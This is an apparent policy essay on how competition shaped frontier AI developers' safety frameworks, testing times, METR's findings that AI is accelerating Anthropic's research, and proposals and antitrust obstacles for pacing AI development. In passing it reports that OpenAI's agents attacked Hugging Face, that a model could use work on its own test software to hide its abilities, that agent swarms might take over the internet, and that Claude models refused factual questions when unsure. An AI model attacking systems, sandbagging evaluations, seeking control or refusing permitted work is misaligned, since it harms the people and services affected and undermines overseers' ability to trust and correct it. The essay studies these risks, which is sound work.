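Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, and by the time a long laboratory study of biological risks had finished, more powerful models were already available. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might also be unable to build some safeguards for future models, and the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

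Anthropic also blamed competition. One executive told *TIME* that making such commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is the clearest case of a developer relaxing a safety commitment and citing its rivals as a reason.

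However, Anthropic was responding to what it expected rivals to do. It feared that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, but it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had become expensive, judging by its own account that it had met the level 3 requirements at a reasonable cost.

An appendix describes when Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model, which the company defines as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research.

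| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
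| Competitors are close behind and their precautions are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in the appendix, but it follows from the other three and is the closest to the present market. OpenAI and Google are within a few points of Anthropic on the main indices, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that it is alone. Its promise now works like the leader's choice in the racing model, where a developer is only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so. But any company is always free to pause, and the old policy was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom to continue.

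In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. He considers competitive pressure an oversimplified but not incorrect explanation. The policy had always allowed the board to revise it, so Anthropic broke no rule by rewriting it. But people who trusted the company because of those commitments have reason to feel misled.

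The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish a detailed risk report every three to six months, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by the August edition because it revealed alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. If METR's estimate of the doubling time is right, the tasks that models can complete become about 1.8 to 3.2 times as long between reports, so Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.

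In its 2026 policy, Anthropic does not promise to keep its finances ready for a pause. It has since committed to about $900 billion of compute, much of which it must pay for even if it is not training anything.

### OpenAI and Google add clauses of their own

Under the Preparedness Framework it revised in April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected model would already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm.

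Google DeepMind had included a similar clause two months earlier, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organizations in the field "adopt similar protocols". Google's reason was that some precautions protect society only if every developer with equally capable models takes them. Preventing one model from helping terrorists make a weapon, for example, achieves little if they can use another company's model.

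That reasoning is sound for one developer but dangerous when several adopt it, because a single careless release by a trailing developer could give all three leading developers grounds to lower their standards at once. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect, but a developer can relax its standards a great deal and still be more protective than a very careless rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against threats from advanced AI.

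OpenAI's revised framework also relies more on automated tests that can keep up with rapid releases, according to The Decoder. Automation lets a developer run more tests in less time, but it mostly finds dangers that somebody has already thought to look for.

### How much time testers get

OpenAI reportedly spent a week testing GPT-4o in 2024, an early sign that testing was getting shorter. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

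Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. xAI published its safety report for Grok 4 about a month after releasing the model. Late publication doesn't prove that a company skipped safety tests, but customers used the models in the meantime without knowing the results.

In early December 2025, Sam Altman responded to Google's Gemini 3, released two weeks earlier, by declaring a "code red" and telling OpenAI staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and other products, and released GPT-5.2 on December 11. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. An OpenAI executive said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and that the code red wasn't why it came out that week. Competition from Google affected OpenAI's priorities and probably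 its schedule. But the employees were reportedly concerned about product quality, and there is no good evidence that OpenAI dropped any safety tests.

Testers were still short of time in 2026. In its February system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model "under time pressure" to repair the software for the model's own tests. A model could exploit such work to hide its abilities. Anthropic also wrote that ruling out dangerous research abilities in this model required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

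The outside evaluator METR (2026) had only ten business days of access to a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before publishing its assessment on September 1. It relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

Ten business days is more than some testers reportedly got in 2025, but far less than the six months for GPT-4. If two more weeks of tests had delayed the launch, the delay would have cost about $180 million, based on the earlier estimate of $13 million a day. That is roughly one day of Anthropic's revenue, though it excludes the loss of customers who might have switched to OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra two days after the launch. Anthropic could have avoided this cost by giving METR access earlier.

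### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better access for its study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that the equivalent of two or three full-time METR employees worked inside the company between mid-August and late October 2026. They examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

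METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

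The factor of two is a threshold in Anthropic's policy, which counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would have had without significant help from AI, and if automation is a plausible cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

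In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had criticized the February edition more harshly, saying that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's use of a small staff survey as evidence.

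Anthropic could defend its public wording, because the result depends on the baseline. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. Measured against that rate, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is below the threshold of 2. But readers could not tell from "not yet by a factor of 2" that the company's own estimate was so close.

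On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. At that threshold, the 2025 policy would have required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. The 2026 policy recommends similar security for the industry, while Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review. The rewrite removed a firm requirement nine months before it would probably have applied.

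Competition also limited what outsiders could learn from METR's study, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers. Withholding it protects Anthropic's commercial position, but may also be good for safety, since publishing the details could speed up the race if every developer could use them.

### When developers held back

Anthropic's most expensive known delay came before it had a safety framework. It finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly to allow more time for safety tests and partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the industry. Anthropic was small and the market didn't yet exist, so it couldn't have known how much it was giving up. The race started anyway, and other developers may have learned from this not to wait.

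In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Those organisations could then repair their systems before criminals had a similar tool. Anthropic lost some sales, but it may not have had enough compute to serve everyone, and the announcement advertised its lead. In June OpenAI agreed to let the government screen users of a new model, but this is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint because the government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

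In October, Anthropic announced the suspension of live internet access in its internal evaluations. A less visible drawback is that a developer that tests agents offline learns less about how they will behave on the web, where many customers want to use them. Anthropic accepted this drawback a few weeks before going public, when it had good reason to avoid bad news but also to avoid another incident.

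Developers have also let outsiders examine them. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in trial risk assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Still, an evaluator who needs a company's permission to publish and hopes to be invited back may soften criticism without being asked.

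In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Each company risked bad publicity from its main competitor's findings. But all the models were already on sale, so the tests couldn't delay their launch.

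### How much of the change did competition cause?

Politics changed at about the same time as the frameworks. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and Google and OpenAI published their clauses within the next three months. A developer that had expected its voluntary rules to become law for everyone might now have to follow them alone. Competition was also getting closer. No developer has held the lead for much more than three months since the spring of 2025. Because these changes came so close together, we can't tell from the dates alone how much politics and competition each contributed to the changes in the frameworks.

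The wording of the frameworks is more helpful, because all three companies now make some precautions depend on what other developers do. Neither better knowledge nor a new president would explain that condition if the companies weren't competing. If Anthropic had only learned that its thresholds were vague, it could have written clearer ones and kept the promise to pause. Its longer testing interval does look like a revision based on better knowledge. Politics probably made the competitive pressure worse, because a law that bound every developer would have let each keep its promises without falling behind.

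Growing capability explains the timing of the changes. In 2023, a promise to pause placed almost no burden on Anthropic, because its models were far from the thresholds. OpenAI likewise wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* that its models had been too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, and that this was about to change. Both companies made their commitments more flexible shortly before the original versions would have begun to restrict them. We would expect this pattern if competition matters most when a precaution starts to become a burden.

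Competition also helped spread the safety frameworks. Anthropic published its policy partly to encourage a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. No developer wanted to look less responsible than its rivals. This kind of competition can produce documents, tests and published reports, which are relatively cheap and good for a company's reputation, but so far it hasn't produced a firm promise to stop development.

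### Are the leaders more careful than the followers?

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of independent experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. No company scored better than a D for its plans to control AI that is more capable than people.

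The three developers at the frontier therefore did much better than the five behind them. Stafford and colleagues' model of a frustrated follower would predict this, but so would the simpler explanation that richer companies can afford larger safety teams. Neither explanation fits every case. Meta earned about $60 billion in 2025 and still got a D, and xAI got a D in July 2025, the same month Grok 4 matched the world's best model. A company's own priorities seem to matter at least as much as its rank or wealth.

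The index has its own biases. The institute wants much stricter limits on AI than the companies do, though the expert panel decides the grades. The panel relies heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that works carefully but says little will get a poor grade. This may affect the Chinese companies most. A good grade can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic had the highest overall score in December 2025 and dropped its promise to pause twelve weeks later.

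## Can rivals agree to slow down?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make some of their precautions depend on what competitors do, so an agreement to slow down together could in principle satisfy all three. But each developer would gain the most if the others slowed down and it didn't.

### Why such an agreement is hard to keep

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In this illustrative table, the first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets.

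| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each get one more point by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers.

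The problem is easier if developers fear the technology enough. If the risk that even a lone racer might cause a disaster lowers the value of racing against a slow rival from 4 points to 2, A prefers to slow down whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Reliable information about B could then be enough, without any punishment. Fudenberg and Koh found a similar situation at intermediate levels of danger. Anthropic described its own preferences this way in June 2026, writing that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

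Nobody knows which of the two situations the developers are really in. To work in the harder one, an agreement needs four things:

1. A limit that outsiders can measure, such as a number of days or an amount of training compute.
2. A way to check it. Anyone can see a release, but outsiders can't see which model a company's own researchers are using.
3. A penalty that costs more than cheating gains. Cheating gains 1 point in the table, so if inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to cost more than 2.
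4. Few enough parties. If each developer is 95% likely to comply, there is an 86% chance that three will all comply, but only a 60% chance that ten will.

The parties also have to agree on what starts the slowdown, what ends it and who decides. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The letter included no inspections or penalties. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

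### From a staff letter to a legislative plan

In 2026, calls for a slowdown came from within the industry. On June 4, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to ask explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. On July 28, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei.

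Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI supported them, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

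In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned about reckless development. The same month, Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

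Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as some banks do for their regulators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

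OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei the day his essay came out. On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) was less impressed and summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

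On November 30 Amodei outlined a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives it five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the developers.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- A "speed limit" would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
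- The government could block training that it considered too risky.

The executives had already disagreed over who should enforce such rules. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release immediately, like the one that regulates aircraft. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body with government oversight, starting with voluntary reviews. Altman proposed an American-led international forum that could deny countries and companies access to frontier models.

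### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

At METR's doubling time, the tasks that AI can complete become about 1.5 times as long in 60 days and 1.8 times as long in 90. A developer that made no progress for that long would fall behind an active rival by the same factor.

But a developer could keep making progress under Amodei's proposal, because its researchers could still use the previous model. If they worked at 80% of the speed the new model would allow, a 90-day wait would set the developer back by 18 days of progress, or a factor of about 1.1. If every developer waited, none would lose ground to another.

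The wait would matter far more if AI learned to build its own successors quickly. If each model took two weeks to produce the next, there could be 26 generations in a year. A 90-day wait before each generation began work would cut that to three or four. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That would still allow 13 generations a year, though Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

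Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger". A developer could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements. A rule that measured each model against the last one to complete a wait would prevent this, but whether a model counted as "much stronger" would still depend on the choice of test.

### The case against pacing

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture". The charge, as Fortune (2026) explains it, is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would drive out start-ups and open-weight models. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process that makers of generic drugs can't afford. Some researchers also doubt the danger. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*,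 Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accuses the big companies of joining a "hype train".

Anthropic might well profit from such rules, but the danger could still be real, and METR's findings about the speed of Anthropic's progress are some outside evidence for it. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all want to regulate only the small class of frontier models, so most start-ups would be exempt. A few resident evaluators would also cost very little compared with training such a model. The charge that the rules would hurt Anthropic's competitors is more convincing for open-weight developers, because a government worried that released weights can't be recalled could block their models while approving Anthropic's.

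Another objection is that a slowdown helps whoever is ahead when it begins. If all development stopped today, Anthropic and OpenAI would keep the best models, while Meta and xAI would lose their chance to catch up. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

If each developer instead had to wait after finishing a much stronger model, the ranking could change. The leader would reach each new level first and have to wait while its competitors kept working. If the rule applied only to models stronger than any existing one, followers would seldom have to wait, and the leader's advantage would shrink. That would be fairer to the followers, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead makes the race more dangerous. Lawmakers may have to choose between protecting the leader and encouraging a closer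 race.

Developers outside the agreement could also overtake those inside it. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the leaders, and the longest proposed wait is also three months. Since research would continue during the wait, the leaders would probably lose weeks of their lead rather than all of it. But they would lose those weeks again with every generation, so American developers could not keep waiting indefinitely without a larger lead or China's cooperation. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls for this reason. He also welcomes a new hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. The hotline could help in an emergency, but neither country could use it to verify what the other is training.

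Senator Bernie Sanders thinks this pacing is much too weak. He wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The magazine *Reason* reports that in September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would do both and also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Amodei's own warnings support Sanders's position. If AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, a three-month wait is useful only if researchers find a solution in that time, and the wait would end even if they found none.

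Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it would delay AI's benefits and let authoritarian states build the technology first, and that developers can learn to make AI safe. His plan is stricter than the waiting period alone, because it would also let the government stop risky training altogether. A ban would have its own problems, because lawmakers would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it and persuade other countries to join. Still, Sanders's side has the better argument about timing. A developer should have to show that a model is safe before the wait ends, however long that takes.

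The think tank IFP takes a position between the two. It considers "pacing" a vague term and warns that slowing down would delay the benefits of better AI. But it supports some preparation, partly because a government that acts in a panic might choose worse policies, such as broad bans on new data centres.

Neither Sanders's bill nor Amodei's plan is likely to become law soon. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh notes, and Newsweek cites a poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI. But President Trump prefers light regulation, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill would have to survive a veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Even Amodei's milder proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026),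 in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### When is it illegal to slow down together?

Without a new law, developers would have to make their own agreement, and antitrust law might forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as a limit on output.

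The risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which other developers stop work on similar models when one model fails a safety test.

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and calls the pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still stops the others |
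| The developers promise one another to pause | High, because a court might treat the promise as illegal per se |

Written commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause work, but they are also good evidence of an agreement, so they could help a plaintiff prove that the pause was illegal.

Safety may not excuse an agreement between rivals to slow down under antitrust law. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe. But a company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation that might precede such a ruling, and the risk of triple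 damages.

The first such suit came six days after Amodei's September essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so made the subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 10% less for a year, the loss would be $240 million for every 10 million subscribers, or $720 million in triple damages.

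The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. OpenAI also later released GPT-6.2 in November, which suggests it wasn't limiting its output. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The suit could still discourage executives from discussing the specific dates and limits that a real agreement to slow down would need.

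### Safety standards and official permission

Competitors have more freedom to agree on safety standards, such as a common test for dangerous abilities. Courts usually judge such agreements under the rule of reason, and are more likely to approve a standard that leaves each company free to decide when to release its products. Even so, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic, when they tested each other's models in 2025, tested only those already on sale.

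Authorities have good reason to be suspicious of technical cooperation. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers with a common safety standard could, in effect, agree that none of them would exceed it.

American law already offers some protection, and lawmakers and lawyers have suggested more.

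| Route | What it offers | Does it cover a joint slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research gets the rule of reason, and damages may not be tripled | No, it excludes limits on output |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Companies may exchange information about cyber threats | No |
| Business review letter from the Justice Department | The department gives its opinion of a specific plan in advance | Possibly, but private plaintiffs could still sue |
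| New guidelines to replace those withdrawn in December 2024 | Agencies explain which cooperation they accept | Possibly, but courts need not follow them |
| A new exemption from Congress | Antitrust law no longer applies to the conduct it names | Yes, if Congress writes it that way |
| A law that requires the wait | Companies obey the law instead of making an agreement | Yes |

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. This is probably right for tests and incident reports, but a joint delay remains the hardest case.

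Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to protect themselves from competition, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption.

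Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but the two requests don't contradict each other. A company that wants Congress to impose a speed limit on everyone might also want permission for a voluntary one until then. Independent experts also mostly oppose an exemption. In a November survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), their most common answer was that developers need guidance from the agencies instead. One pointed to the long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that reduce competition. Business review letters seem the best option for now, because officials could approve one narrow plan and refuse another. But the letters would do little to stop a suit like the subscribers'.

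### Promises that need no agreement

A developer can also make a promise that doesn't depend on a deal with its rivals. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

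If OpenAI kept this promise, it could do more for safety than a short wait. The leader would lose its closest competitor and gain that competitor's researchers and compute, so it could be much more careful. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival qualified, and the charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or give a way to estimate the chance of success. OpenAI has given no public sign of ever using the clause, and has instead been trying to win customers from Anthropic, the rival with the strongest claim to be safety-conscious.

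OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with a rival and assist it would be much harder to carry out now than in 2018, because OpenAI has far more investors to satisfy and suppliers to pay. Antitrust law could be a problem too. Felstead explains that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but to assist a rival it would probably need that rival's consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement.

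Anthropic has kept some smaller promises of its own. It let METR's evaluators work inside the company and adopted the 14-day wait before any law required one. It also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

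At METR's doubling time, task length grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks, though Anthropic can continue its other research. This step is better evidence of restraint than a statement of support, because a competitor could use the time to get ahead. But it is limited, and Anthropic told investors it would adopt the rest of Amodei's plan only if the whole industry did. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although other news may have moved them.
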